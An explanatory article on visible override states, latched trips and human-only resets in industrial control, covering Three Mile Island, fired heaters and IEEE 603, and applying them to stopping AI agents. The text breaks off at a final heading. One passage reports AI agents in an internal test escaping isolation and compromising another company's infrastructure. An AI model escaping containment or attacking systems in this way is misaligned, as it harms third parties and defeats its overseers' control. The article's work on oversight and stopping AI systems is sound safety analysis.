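# Visible override states that only a human can reset, in industrial control and in AI systems

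## Stops, interlocks, bypasses and the people who supervise them

A machine or plant is in an override state when something has displaced its normal automatic control. A protective device may have stopped the equipment, a person may have taken over, or someone may have switched off a protection. Industries that run dangerous equipment have conventions for showing people that an override is active and for returning to normal, and in many cases only a deliberate human action may end the override. The same problems now arise with AI systems that act by themselves over long tasks.

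A bakery's dough mixer has most of the parts of a protective system. Its blades turn in a bowl under a hinged lid, which serves as the guard, and a switch at the hinge senses whether the lid is shut. If the baker lifts the lid while the blades are turning, the switch opens, a power contactor (a heavy relay) cuts power to the motor, and the blades stop. The baker is the *operator*, the person who supervises the running machine and can act on it. Lifting the lid creates a *demand*, the occurrence of a condition that calls for a protective action. The automatic stop is a *trip*, and the contactor is the *final element*, the part that physically carries out the protective action. The mixer is then in its *safe state*, in which the hazard is absent or controlled, with the power off and the blades still. But some chemical reactions stay safe only while cooling continues, so cutting all power would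 make them more dangerous.

If the baker now presses the start button with the lid still up, nothing happens because of an *interlock*, a device or rule that blocks an action while a stated condition holds. Machine builders use the word more loosely. In ISO 14119, *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard for such devices, an interlocking guard blocks the dangerous motion while the guard is open and gives a stop command if someone opens it during that motion. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, separates these two functions in its guidance on control systems. A trip responds to a hazard that has begun, and it should not reset itself unless the designer can justify that. An interlock prevents anyone from starting the hazard, and by its nature it releases as soon as the condition clears.

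A trip that does not reset itself needs a *latch*, logic that keeps a state in force after its cause has gone. With a latched trip, the blades stay still after the baker shuts the lid. The *reset* is the deliberate action that releases the latch. It permits a restart but does not cause one. The *restart* is a separate command, given here with the start button.

The red button on the mixer's side is an *emergency stop*. A single human action starts it, and it takes priority over every other function. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2006), the second edition of the emergency stop standard (ISO 13850), requires the function to be available at all times and in every operating mode. It must not interfere with equipment for freeing trapped people, and the operator must be able to press the button without first considering the consequences. The third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), keeps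 both the single action and the priority over other functions.

A stop button does nothing until somebody presses it, and ISO does not accept it as a substitute for guards. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a man who fell at the bottom of an escalator at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026 and was caught in the steps. Riders went past him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button. A transit employee finally stopped the escalator, and the man died ten days later.

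A *bypass* deliberately disables a protective function while the system keeps running. For example, a baker who wants to scrape the bowl while the blades turn can tape down the hinge switch so that the mixer runs with its lid open. ISO calls the improvised kind "defeat" and lists readily available objects that people use for it, including screws, coins, adhesive tape, string and wire. Other bypasses are legitimate. A technician may need to test a sensor without shutting down the whole plant, so designers provide a bypass switch.

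### Three meanings of "override"

Engineers use the word "override" for three different events, and the differences matter to anyone looking at a panel.

A control-room operator sometimes takes over from the automation, switching a flow controller from automatic to manual and setting the valve by hand, perhaps because the controller is oscillating around its target. This need not be dangerous, and the protective system remains active. Others in the room need to see who has control of the valve and at what setting, because a colleague who believes the controller is still working will expect it to respond to a disturbance. To hand control back, the operator checks that the controller's target suits the present flow and returns the valve to automatic.

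In other cases a protective system, such as a trip, an interlock or an emergency stop that somebody has pressed, overrides the person or the controller. The controller may keep signalling a valve to open, and the operator may keep pressing the start button, without effect. HSE wants a protective system to indicate both that a demand has occurred and that the necessary actions have taken place. A lamp marked "tripped" would show only the command, not the result. To return to normal after a trip or emergency stop, people have to find the cause, deal with it, reset and then restart. An interlock usually only needs the blocking condition to end.

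"Override" has a nearly opposite meaning when a person disables the protection. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Functional safety* (2009), which reproduces the 2003 text of the international standard for process plants, lists "overrides", "inhibits" and "bypasses" in one line and requires the designer to specify how operators will clear them. HSE asks for procedures on who may authorise such an override, how staff record and review it, and what its reset requires. After a trip the plant has visibly stopped, but under a bypass it runs as before and every reading may be normal, so the display has to keep showing that a protection is missing. Returning to normal means restoring the protection and checking that it works, which may not require a stop or restart.

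A lamp labelled "OVERRIDE" could mean that the plant is safe and idle, or that it is running without a safeguard. "Bypass" is a better word for a disabled protection, and "trip", "interlock" or "emergency stop" are better for protective action.

### The layers of a plant

A chemical plant has the same parts as the mixer but distributes them over several systems. The *basic process control system* reads temperatures, pressures and flows and moves valves to keep the process where the operators want it. If a reading passes a set limit, an alarm alerts an operator, who should correct it. If the operator does not do so in time, a *safety instrumented system*, with its own sensors, logic and final elements, trips the process. The Bureau of Indian Standards calls any independent mechanism that reduces risk a *protection layer*. Its diagram of a typical plant shows further layers outside these, first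 equipment that limits the damage, then evacuation procedures and emergency broadcasts to the neighbourhood.

Designers can rely on the first three layers to very different degrees. According to HSE, a designer may not claim that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than 10⁻⁵ times an hour, or about once in eleven years. An operator in a well-designed system typically fails to take the correct action on one demand in ten. Exceptional care with alarms, instructions and training may reduce this to one in a hundred, the lowest rate HSE allows. Protective systems have four grades, called safety integrity levels. On average, the lowest grade fails on between one demand in ten and one in a hundred, and the highest on fewer than one in ten thousand.

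Together the layers achieve far more than any of them could alone. Take a control system that fails at the rate just given, an operator who misses one alarm in ten, and a protective system that fails on one demand in a hundred. The accident happens only when all three fail:

10⁻⁵ per hour × 0.1 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁸ per hour

That is about once in 11,000 years. But the figures can be multiplied only if the layers fail independently, which is the main reason for keeping the protective layer separate. Suppose a single pressure sensor feeds the controller, the alarm and the trip, and sticks at too low a reading once in a hundred years. The controller then drives the real pressure up, no alarm sounds, and the trip logic receives no sign of a demand. The accident rate is now about once in a hundred years, however good the rest of the equipment is. The Bureau of Indian Standards text describes this case,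 in which the failure of a shared component immediately creates a demand that the protective system may be unable to respond to.

A control system that does not meet the standard must be separate and independent enough that it cannot compromise the protective functions. The two systems may exchange information, and they may even share a sensor or a valve if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. Separation is also useful because engineers change control systems far more often than protective ones, as the 61508 Association (2023), an industry group for functional safety, points out, and separate hardware lets staff identify the protective part and secure it. The association notes that some integrated designs use one engineering workstation for both systems, normally with access protection against accidental changes to the protective side.

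Unless the plant's safety specification directs otherwise, the standard also requires a manual control, such as an emergency stop button, that operates the final elements without going through the protective logic. A person can then stop the plant when the logic has not, even if a fault has disabled the protective computer.

Each industry has its own standards for these arrangements. IEC 61511 covers instrumented protection in process plants. According to IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the process sector includes chemicals, oil and gas, paper, pharmaceuticals, food and non-nuclear power generation. For machinery, ISO 13849 covers the safety-related parts of control systems, and ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop. IEEE 603 sets criteria for the safety systems of nuclear power stations. Its definition of these systems, as quoted by the American nuclear regulator (NRC, 1999), includes those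 relied on to "shut down the reactor and maintain it in a safe shutdown condition".

### AI agents

HSE's guidance was written when parts of IEC 61508, the parent standard of IEC 61511, were still drafts, but it already has an entry on expert systems. These systems normally advised operators. HSE considered it novel to use an expert system, or any other "deductive or learning system", to control a process directly, and called for an adequate assessment of the risks.

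Learning systems now act directly in many places outside process plants. An *agent* is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools. It might search a company's files, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. Perez describes agents as combinations of large language models with tools, credentials, cloud infrastructure and human users, and stresses that their errors have real-world effects, such as erasing a filesystem or liquidating a portfolio. In July 2026, during an internal test of cyber capabilities at the AI company OpenAI, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to communicate and broke out to the open internet. About 700 of them compromised the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents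 only days later.

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to interrupt high-risk systems "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". Perez surveyed forty instruments of AI governance and found binding requirements for stopping in only seven. None gave a complete account of how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume. Industrial engineers handle the last of these with latches and resets. Perez also examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly eighty per cent. Two language models did the coding, under a protocol fixed in advance, so the figure is best treated as approximate.

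Dividing an agent into two parts helps show where a stop could act. The *model* is the trained network, which takes in text and other data and by itself can only produce more text. The *host program* is the conventional software that runs the model and carries out the actions specified in the model's output. When an agent deletes a file, the model outputs a request for the deletion as text, and the host program reads and executes it. The host program can also reject the request, so it is one of several places where somebody can stop an agent. It is ordinary code that programmers can inspect and test.

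The model, by contrast, is *opaque*, meaning that nobody can reliably predict its behaviour from its internal state, even though an engineer with access to the machine can copy every number in the network. Industrial equipment has concealed faults too, and engineers look for them with proof tests, in which they trigger a protective function and watch whether it operates. They know what a sound valve is and what it should do when the signal comes, but there is no comparably short list of things to check for a language model that may receive any text at all.

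Some protective conventions seem to work well even when no one can see inside the system. Cutting the mixer's power stops it whatever has gone wrong in the motor, and a host program can refuse a request without anyone knowing why the model made it. Other conventions look more doubtful. Before resetting the mixer, the baker checks that no hand or spoon is in the bowl, but no one can inspect an opaque model this way. The question is which conventions for stopping a system, showing its override state and resetting it depend on knowing its internal state.

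## Showing what the system did, not what it was told to do

Suppose the bakery's mixer has a lamp marked "STOPPED". An electrician could connect it to the command circuit that signals the contactor to open, to the contactor itself, or to a sensor on the shaft that turns the blades. Normally the baker could not tell which one the electrician had chosen. But the contacts inside a contactor sometimes weld together, and then the blades keep turning despite the signal to open. The lamp would still light if it were connected to the command circuit, but not if it were connected to the contactor or the shaft sensor.

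A property of a system is *visible* on a display if any two states of the system that look the same on the display also agree on that property. Write *d*(*s*) for what the display shows when the system is in state *s*, and *p*(*s*) for the value of the property in that state. Then *p* is visible on *d* if, for all states *s* and *t*,

*d*(*s*) = *d*(*t*) implies *p*(*s*) = *p*(*t*).

If this holds, somebody could write a table that gives the one correct value of the property for every reading of the display. No such table exists if even two states look the same on the display but differ in the property. The definition concerns only the information on the display, so people can still overlook a property that is visible in this sense.

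### Four states of a relief valve

A relief valve opens to let off excess pressure and then closes. The control system can command it to open or close, and the valve can actually be open or closed, which makes four states. Suppose a lamp lights whenever the command is "open".

| | Valve actually closed | Valve actually open |
|---|---|---|
| **Command: close** | Lamp dark. The valve is shut, as intended. | Lamp dark. Fluid is escaping, and the panel looks normal. |
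| **Command: open** | Lamp lit. The valve has failed to open, and the pressure stays high. | Lamp lit. The valve is letting off pressure, as intended. |

In the top row, the lamp is dark in both cells although the valve's position differs, so the lamp does not show the position. An operator who assumes it does will be wrong in the top right and bottom left cells. The top right error is harder to notice because a relief valve is shut nearly all the time, so the operator expects a dark lamp. A valve that fails to open at least leaves a high pressure reading elsewhere on the panel.

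If the lamp is connected to a sensor on the valve, it shows the valve's position but not the command, so the operator can see that the valve is open but not that it was commanded to close. With one lamp for the command and another for the position, the operator can distinguish all four combinations of command and position and see when the two disagree.

The table also shows why a competent designer might choose the first lamp. If the valve always moved as commanded, only the top left and bottom right cells could occur, and a lamp on the command circuit would correctly show the valve's position. That lamp is unreliable only if the valve can stick. Any claim that a display makes something visible therefore depends on which faults the designer has allowed for.

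### Three Mile Island

The situation in the top right cell of the table occurred at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station in Pennsylvania, on 28 March 1979. At about four in the morning, the pumps supplying water to the second reactor's steam generators stopped. The steam generators could no longer remove enough heat, so the pressure in the reactor's cooling circuit rose and a relief valve opened, as it should have. Within seconds the reactor shut down and the pressure fell. The control system signalled the relief valve to close, but the valve stuck open and cooling water kept escaping through it.

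The operators saw the valve's lamp go out and concluded that the valve had shut. According to the President's Commission, which investigated the accident, the lamp showed only that a signal to close had gone to the valve, not whether the valve had closed. The plant had installed the lamp because the same valve had stuck open in an incident about a year earlier, but the lamp could not show operators if that happened again.

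The valve stayed open for two hours and twenty-two minutes, until the operators closed a second valve in the same line. By then the upper part of the core was no longer covered by water, and roughly half the core eventually melted.

Other instruments showed signs of the leak. The pipe downstream of the relief valve was hot, which normally indicates an open valve. But the operators were used to high readings there because of a small leak that predated the accident, and they knew that the valve had just opened and that even a brief opening would have heated the pipe. They couldn't tell from the heat whether the valve had shut again.

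They also misread the water level in the pressurizer, a tank that keeps the cooling circuit under pressure and normally holds water with steam above it. They used this level to judge how much water was in the whole circuit. As the pressure fell, water elsewhere in the circuit began to boil, and the steam pushed water up into the pressurizer, where the leak was. The level rose while the circuit was losing water, so the operators believed the circuit was becoming too full and cut back the emergency supply. After the accident, an NRC bulletin called for instructions that operators examine the pressurizer's pressure and other readings rather than rely on its level alone. Two readings together can distinguish states that look the same on either one, since a high level with a low and falling pressure does not fit a circuit that is simply full.

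But somebody has to know what the combination means. The President's Commission found that the operators knew about saturation, when water is at its boiling point for its pressure, in general terms but had never received specific training about its dangers in the core. The operating company believed that saturation had occurred in the incident a year earlier, but it had not emphasised the hazards to them. The commission therefore treated the lamp as one of several causes, saying it "contributed to the confusion". An indication of the valve's true position would have given the operators a plain reason to close the second valve, the step that finally stopped the leak, even though it would not have taught them about saturation.

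A different display problem affected the emergency feedwater, the backup supply to the steam generators. Its pumps started automatically and an operator saw them running, but a closed valve on each of the two lines kept the water from reaching the steam generators. Lights on the panel showed that both valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag reportedly covered one light, and nobody has established why the crew missed the other. About eight minutes passed before an operator noticed the closed valves and opened them. The delay probably did little to worsen the damage to the core, though it added to the crew's confusion.

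The tag hid the light, so operators couldn't see the valve's position even though the wiring was correct. "Pumps running" was true, but it described an earlier step than the one that mattered, which was water reaching the steam generators. The NRC told plants to verify that the emergency feedwater valves were open, to review the positions of all their safety-related valves, and to check that their maintenance and testing procedures return such valves to the correct position afterwards.

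### Feedback from the final element

American rules written after the accident called for a direct indication in the control room of whether relief valves are open or closed. A detector on the valve or a flow measurement in the pipe beyond it can provide this. These signals are *feedback*, evidence that comes back from the equipment after a command has gone out.

The most common feedback device on a valve is the limit switch, which the moving stem operates at the end of its travel. One limit switch marks the fully open position and another marks the fully closed position. A contactor can have an auxiliary contact, which carries a signal instead of the motor's current. In the safety version, a rigid mechanical link prevents the auxiliary contact from closing while any main contact is still closed. If a main contact welds shut, the auxiliary contact can't signal that the contactor has opened,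 so a "STOPPED" lamp wired to it in the mixer described above would stay dark.

Feedback can be wrong too. A limit switch on a valve's stem shows where the stem is, but the stem can break away from the disc that blocks the flow. The switch may also work loose, and a valve that closes fully may still leak because its seat has worn. A flow meter downstream would detect a broken stem, and perhaps the leak, but it can also fail and may miss a small flow. Engineers can therefore check several points: the command, the stem, the flow, and the pressure or temperature that the protective action was meant to change. Each point closer to the hazard rules out more ways the action could have failed, and the earlier points help locate the fault. In its podcast on IEC 61511, the process safety consultancy Kenexis mentions the tiny lights on a computer's output cards that show whether an output is energised.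 It considers them a poor operator interface, but a technician can use them to check whether a signal left the computer.

Feedback devices also need testing, which can be physically difficult. To test the switch that shows a valve is fully open, someone has to open the valve fully, and Kenexis points out that a person may not be strong enough to do this if the valve is six feet across. If a valve is high above the floor, the designer might add a chain so that staff can operate it from the ground. If nobody provides for the test, a broken limit switch may go unnoticed until a trip. HSE notes that when equipment detects few of its own faults, as is usual in the lower grades of protective system, its integrity depends critically on the interval between proof tests.

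### "Demand made" and "action completed"

The same reasoning applies to a whole protective system, for which HSE asks for two indications, one for the demand and one for the completed action. If neither appears, the plant is running normally, and if both appear, the trip has worked. A demand without a completed action means that the protection has failed and somebody must act at once, perhaps by using the manual stop. An action without a demand may mean that a fault caused a false trip or that somebody closed the valve by hand.

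One protective action may involve several final elements. Kenexis gives the example of a fired heater, a furnace that burns fuel gas to heat a process fluid. If the gas pressure goes too high, the protective system closes two valves in series in the gas pipe and usually also opens a bleed valve. Either closed valve would stop the gas, so a designer might install one lamp that lights when at least one of them has closed. The lamp would correctly show that the gas is off, but it would not show that one valve had stuck open, leaving no backup. Separate position indications for the two valves make that failure visible.

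Valves also take time to move, so for some seconds after a trip the command and the position will disagree even though nothing is wrong. A display can show "closing" during the normal travel time and raise an alarm only if the valve has not closed by the end of it. The time limit matters because HSE defines a protective system's performance as carrying out its function in a timely manner. A valve that has failed to close on a trip is too urgent for a log, but HSE accepts that some discrepancies belong in one, so that they do not leave alarms standing on the panel for no purpose. Staff may then need a way to judge which logged events need prompt attention.

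Some protective actions have no completion point. Emergency cooling keeps a process safe only while the coolant flows, and HSE warns that such active measures depend heavily on electricity and other supplies. The operator needs to see the current flow, because an indicator that lit when cooling started and then stayed lit would show only that cooling had started.

### Dark lamps

A correctly connected lamp can still burn out. Kenexis describes a hypothetical operator who is about to open a reactor vessel and takes an unlit red lamp as a sign that this is safe. The lamp may be unlit because the danger has passed or because the filament has burned out. In terms of the definition, the possible states now include a failed lamp, so a vessel that is safe to open and one that is not can look the same to the operator.

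One remedy is a lamp test, usually a button that lights every lamp on the panel. A lamp that stays dark needs replacing. The test checks the lamps and the wiring between them and the test circuit, but not the sensor in the plant or the cable leading from it. A lamp can also fail after it passes the test.

Kenexis also describes using two lamps, arranged so that one is always lit. For a valve, one lamp would show "open" and the other "closed". If the valve is closed and the "closed" lamp burns out, both are dark, which never happens with a settled valve and working lamps. The operator can't tell whether the valve is open, closed or partway through its travel, or whether the panel has lost power, but does know that the valve's position is uncertain. With only a "closed" lamp, the same burnt-out bulb would have wrongly indicated that the valve was open.

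Colour alone is a poor way to label the two lamps. In oil and gas, according to Kenexis, a green light on a pump means it is running and all is well, whereas many people from power generation take red to mean that equipment is energised. An engineer who moves from one industry to the other could mistake a running pump for a stopped one. Labelling the lamps "RUNNING" and "STOPPED" prevents this.

### Lost and stale signals

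Computer screens have a weakness similar to that of lamps with filaments. Suppose a screen receives the message "valve closed" at 14:00, the data link fails at 14:01, and the valve opens at 14:05. If the program keeps the last value it received, the screen still shows "closed" at 14:06, just as it would if the link were working and the valve had stayed shut. The value is *stale*, meaning that it was true once but nobody looking at the screen can tell whether it still is.

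A program can detect a stale value if the sensor's computer timestamps each message. The screen can then change the indication to "unknown" when the newest message exceeds a set age. Showing the old value beside it helps, for example "UNKNOWN (last reading: closed, 14:00)", because the operator may have to make a decision before the link returns. This works only if the sensor's computer repeats its reading at regular intervals, even when nothing has changed. Some systems send only changes to save capacity, so a lack of messages may just mean that a working valve has not moved.

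"Unknown" also has to look different from every ordinary state. Programmers can easily get this wrong, because programs often turn a missing number into zero and a missing yes-or-no value into "no". A pump whose signal has failed then appears to be off. The screen itself may also freeze and keep showing old values as if they were current. A running clock on the screen gives some protection, provided that the same program draws both the clock and the values.

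A protective system has to respond in some way to an unknown signal. Many trip circuits treat a lost signal as a demand to trip. Current flows in the circuit during normal operation, so a cut wire has the same effect as a dangerous reading and trips the plant. This causes some needless stops, and for a process that becomes more dangerous when it stops, the designer may prefer an urgent alarm or several sensors that vote. Either way, the operator should be able to distinguish a trip caused by high pressure from one caused by a broken pressure sensor, since they require different repairs.

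### Stopping a program

A software display can have the same fault as the lamp on the command circuit. An accountant might start a program on a remote server to email 10,000 invoices, notice that the prices are wrong, and click "Stop". If the screen changes to "Stopped" as soon as it registers the click, it shows only that the accountant gave the command, and the program may still be sending invoices.

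That one word can refer to three different states. *Stop requested* means the accountant's computer has sent the request. *Stop received* means the program on the server has got it, which the accountant's computer can confirm only from a reply. *Activity ended* means no more invoices are going out. The program may receive the request and still finish its current batch. It may have started helper programs that keep running without it. It may already have handed 600 messages to a separate mail server, which will go on delivering them even if the program stops. With AI agents, the activity that continues after a stop can be more varied, but it arises in the same ways.

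If no reply comes, either the request got lost and invoices are still going out, or the program received the request and its reply got lost. The accountant's computer cannot distinguish these cases, so it should show "stop requested, not confirmed". It can safely send the request again if the programmer has made sure that a second stop request does nothing to a program that has already stopped.

Evidence that the activity has ended has to come from somewhere other than the program's own reply. The server's operating system keeps a list of running programs and can report when one has exited. Like a limit switch, this check is separate from the command and covers only one component. It misses the mail server's queue, and it misses the helpers unless somebody has kept track of them. A count of messages leaving the mail server measures the hazard more directly, as the flow meter did for the valve.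 If that count stays at zero, sending has ended, but the invoices that went out earlier are still in the customers' inboxes, and the accountant needs a separate record of those to correct them.

### Heartbeats

Programs that have to show they are still working often send a *heartbeat*, a short message repeated at a fixed interval. A supervising program changes its display or raises an alarm if no heartbeat arrives within a set time, called the timeout.

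The timeout has to allow for ordinary delays. Say that a program sends a heartbeat every 2 seconds and that the network delays each message by anything from 0 to 3 seconds. Two successive heartbeats from a healthy program may then arrive up to 5 seconds apart. If one message in between gets lost, the gap can reach 7 seconds. In general, to tolerate *m* lost messages in a row, with an interval *T* and a delay that varies by up to *J*, the timeout must be longer than

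(*m* + 1) × *T* + *J*.

Here that is 2 × 2 + 3 = 7 seconds. The display will therefore keep showing "running" for at least 7 seconds after the last heartbeat arrives, even if the program crashed right after sending it. A shorter timeout reveals a crash sooner but produces more false reports. The same trade-off exists in plants with automatic fault detection. HSE notes that integrity there depends on how often the checks run and how long a repair takes.

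A heartbeat shows only that the part of the program that sends heartbeats was working when it sent that one. If that part runs separately from the main task, it can keep sending them on time after the task has stalled or gone wrong. A better design sends a heartbeat only after the main task has completed a recognisable step, though this still does not show that the step was correct.

Missing heartbeats prove only that none has reached the listener. The program may have crashed, the network may have failed, or the computer may be so busy that the messages are late. The program may also be working at full speed with only its heartbeat broken. The indicator should therefore show "unknown", because "stopped" would be a guess. If the supervisor treats missing heartbeats as proof that the program has stopped and starts a replacement, two copies may end up sending invoices.

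Silence can support a firmer conclusion if the supervisor sends the heartbeat to the machine instead of the reverse. The machine has a timer that cuts its power if no heartbeat arrives for, say, 10 seconds, so the supervisor can stop the machine by no longer sending heartbeats. If the last heartbeat takes up to 3 seconds to arrive and the machine takes up to 2 seconds to come to rest after losing power, the supervisor can infer after 15 seconds that the machine has stopped, even if the line between them is dead. This inference depends on the timer and the power switch working, and an engineer can test both in advance by withholding the heartbeat and checking whether the machine stops.

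## Why a stop must outlast its cause

A machine that cuts its own power when heartbeats stop arriving also needs a latch, which keeps the stop in force until a person resets it. If the line recovers a minute later and heartbeats resume, a simple timer would switch the power back on while somebody was still looking for the fault. Some equipment needs a latch even when nobody is nearby, because the stop itself changes the reading that caused it.

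### A fired heater without a latch

Kenexis explains the problem with a fired heater, the gas furnace whose protective system closes two valves in the fuel pipe when the gas pressure goes too high. Suppose the pressure sensor sits between those valves and the burners, and the regulator that should limit the supply pressure has failed. Without a latch, this happens:

1. The pressure at the sensor passes the limit. The valves close and the burners go out.
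2. The gas left in the pipe escapes through the burners, and the measured pressure falls below the limit.
3. The logic no longer receives a demand, so it opens the valves.
4. The regulator is still faulty, so the pressure passes the limit again and the valves close.

The sensor works correctly throughout. But the pressure in step 2 is low because the valves are closed, so the low reading is not evidence that the regulator is working.

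Normally the gas burns as it leaves the burners, so little builds up. When the valves reopen in step 3, the flames are out. Unburnt gas mixes with the air in the firebox until something ignites it, and the walls and tubes may still be hot enough to ignite it. The accumulated gas then burns all at once in an enclosed space and can blow the heater apart. If it does not ignite straight away, the next cycle may add more.

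Operators therefore purge a heater before relighting it, blowing air or steam through the firebox for a set time. Kenexis concedes that some people skip the purge. Valves that reopen by themselves skip it every time, and the risk adds up. Say that a cycle takes 20 seconds and that only one reopening in a hundred causes an explosion. An hour contains 180 cycles, so the chance of at least one explosion in that hour is

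1 − 0.99¹⁸⁰ ≈ 0.84.

### The latch as an equation

A protective computer typically reads its inputs and updates its outputs in repeated scans, many times a second. Let *D* be 1 while there is a demand, *R* be 1 while somebody presses the reset button, and *L* be the state of the latch. On each scan the computer works out

*L*(next) = *D* or (*L* and not *R*).

While *L* is 1, the valves stay closed. A demand sets *L* to 1, and the second term keeps it there after the demand has gone. *L* returns to 0 only if somebody presses reset when there is no demand. For the heater, with many scans left out between the rows:

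| Step | What happens | *D* | *R* | *L* | *L*(next) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The heater runs normally | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | The gas pressure passes the limit | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | The pressure is still high, and the operator presses reset | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | The measured pressure has fallen | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | Staff find and repair the faulty regulator | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | The operator presses reset | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
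| 7 | The start-up sequence, with its purge, may begin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The heater without a latch would have reopened its valves at step 4. From then on the pressure reading is normal although the valves are shut, and an operator who sees only the pressure has no explanation for this. The panel should therefore show the latch as well as the demand. (Alarm lights often have a latch of their own, separate from this one.)

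At step 3 the demand and the reset are both present, and the demand takes priority. A programmer could easily write the equation as (*D* or *L*) and not *R* instead. The result would differ only at step 3, where the latch would release and the valves would open despite the high pressure that had closed them. A jammed reset button would be worse, because with *R* stuck at 1, *L* could never become 1. The heater would have no protection, and nobody would notice until the next demand. With the correct equation, a jammed button leaves *L*(next) = *D*, so the heater loses its latch and can cycle as before, but it still trips. Designers avoid losing the latch by making the logic respond to the button's movement instead of its position.

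Some software clears a fault before checking whether its cause is gone. In Rockwell Automation's *Equipment Sequences and Equipment Sequence step commands*, the command "Clear Failures" removes all failure indications from an automated sequence, and the next scan regenerates the failure if its cause is still present. On a screen, the indication only flickers, but a gas valve that worked the same way could admit gas before the failure was regenerated. In Schneider Electric's *Trip Reset Command*, equipment that switches electrical loads checks first, which is safer. It releases a trip only if it has received the command and every protective function meets its reset conditions.

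Engineers can also build the latch from a relay that current holds in during normal operation. If *H* means "relay held in", so that *H* is the opposite of *L*, the equation becomes

*H*(next) = (not *D*) and (*H* or *R*).

A contact that opens on a demand is in series with the rest of the circuit, so pressing reset cannot send current past it while it is open. A power cut also de-energizes the relay, which stays off when the power returns, so the plant stays tripped until somebody resets it. A program that keeps *L* in ordinary memory may lose the value in a power cut, so the programmer has to make the program start with *L* = 1.

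If a trip cannot be reset while the demand persists, nobody could ever reset a pump's low-flow trip. The trip stops the pump when too little liquid is moving, but a stopped pump produces no flow, so the demand never clears. Kenexis describes the usual solution. The logic keeps the pump stopped for ten seconds to a minute, then suspends the low-flow trip. The pump stays off until an operator presses start, which serves as the reset. If the flow does not reach normal within a set time, the pump stops again. Once the flow has stayed normal for five to ten seconds, the trip becomes active again.

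### What the standards require

The rule for process plants is clause 11.2.7 of IEC 61511-1. The 2003 text, which the Bureau of Indian Standards reproduces, requires that once the safety instrumented system has placed the process in a safe state, "it shall remain in the safe state ...", unless the safety requirements specification directs otherwise. That specification sets out what each protective function must do, so designers may choose automatic release, but they have to write the choice down. The clause does not specify when they may choose it or who must initiate a reset. Kenexis takes the clause to mean that a person must initiate the reset, and advises designers to install a manual reset if the specification doesn't mention resets.

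HSE's rule against self-resetting trips is milder (a "should") and does not apply to interlocks. The equation shows why interlocks are exempt, since they need only *D* and no memory. When the mixer's raised lid blocks a start, the motor never turns, so there is no event to investigate. This reasoning is weaker when the blocked command comes from an automatic controller, which HSE's description of interlocks also covers. A controller may keep signalling a valve to open while the interlock blocks it, and the valve then opens as soon as the condition clears. The designer has to decide whether that sudden movement is safe.

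Clause 5.2 of IEEE 603 also requires protective actions in nuclear power stations to run to completion once they begin. NRC's *Appendix 7.1-C Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) asks reviewers to check the logic diagrams for "seal-in" features, which are latches that let the action finish. If a valve needs 20 seconds to close and the pressure drops back below the limit after 5, a valve without a seal-in would reverse while the pipe was still mostly open.

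If the standard required only that a protective action be completed, the valve could reopen once it had fully closed. IEEE 603 therefore also requires a deliberate operator action to return the system to normal. *Automatic Termination of a Protective Action* (Heil, 1986) reports that, during the ballot on the 1980 edition, a question arose about whether this ruled out stopping a protective action automatically. The standard's developers answered that control of the action may be automatic, and may include ending it, but that this is separate from the return to normal, which requires the operator. An emergency pump, for example, could stop by itself when a tank is full and start again when the level drops. The protective system would remain in control of the pump throughout, and ordinary operation would resume only after an operator had acted.

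US regulations make the 1991 edition of IEEE 603 binding for applications filed since 13 May 1999, although IEEE has published a newer edition (2018). Plants with earlier construction permits have alternatives, such as an older standard or the terms of their original licence. Compliance with the NRC's guidance to reviewers about seal-ins is voluntary.

An emergency stop button usually has its own mechanical latch. When somebody presses the button, it locks in and holds its contacts open until somebody twists or pulls it out. In the equation, *D* stays at 1 while the button is in, so nobody can release the stop from another panel. Anyone who walks past can also see which button is in. Some plants instead use spring-return shutdown buttons, which Kenexis says many engineers prefer. These return to their normal position as soon as the operator lets go. *D* may then be 1 for only a second, and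 the plant stays stopped only if the logic has a latch.

### A robot that has to stand up to be safe

The mixer stays safe with its power off, but a walking robot would fall over. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a safety system around a humanoid that carried small cubes between two stations in a cell of about 3 by 1.5 metres. A light curtain (an array of light beams) guarded the open side. If anything broke a beam or somebody pressed the emergency stop, the safety controller sent a wireless signal to halt, and the robot had to come to a balanced standstill, its safe state. The logic then latched, so the robot could not move again until an operator had cleared the curtain or released the button, and had acknowledged the stop on a screen.

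The latch is conventional, but it only blocks new movement. The robot's balancing program must keep it upright throughout the stop. If that program fails five minutes into the stop, the robot falls even though the latch is still set. Ding and colleagues compare this with an emergency stop circuit from Siemens, their employer, in which two monitored contactors cut the power. Engineers can calculate the contactors' dangerous failure rate, about 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. No such figure exists for the balancing program, so Ding and colleagues do not claim certified safety for the whole robot.

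Twelve trials tested what happens when the robot loses contact with the safety controller. The connection was broken in four different ways, three times each, and the robot reached a balanced standstill within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time. This shows that the design can work, but twelve trials are too few to show how reliable it is. A robot that fell in 22 per cent of such stops would still pass twelve trials in a row about one time in twenty, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. Tests of repeated resets, false trips and stopping distances at different speeds were left for a later study.

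Stopping is risky for a humanoid robot, because stopping too abruptly can topple it, and a robot in mid-step has to put its foot down first. *Safe-stoppability* is the robot's ability to reach a safe posture from its current one when it is told to stop. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026), Ding and colleagues propose a neural network trained to predict safe-stoppability, so that the robot could stop before a safe stop becomes impossible. They think this could reduce the risk, but a prediction learned from data does not by itself provide the failure rate that certification needs.

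### Stops that release themselves

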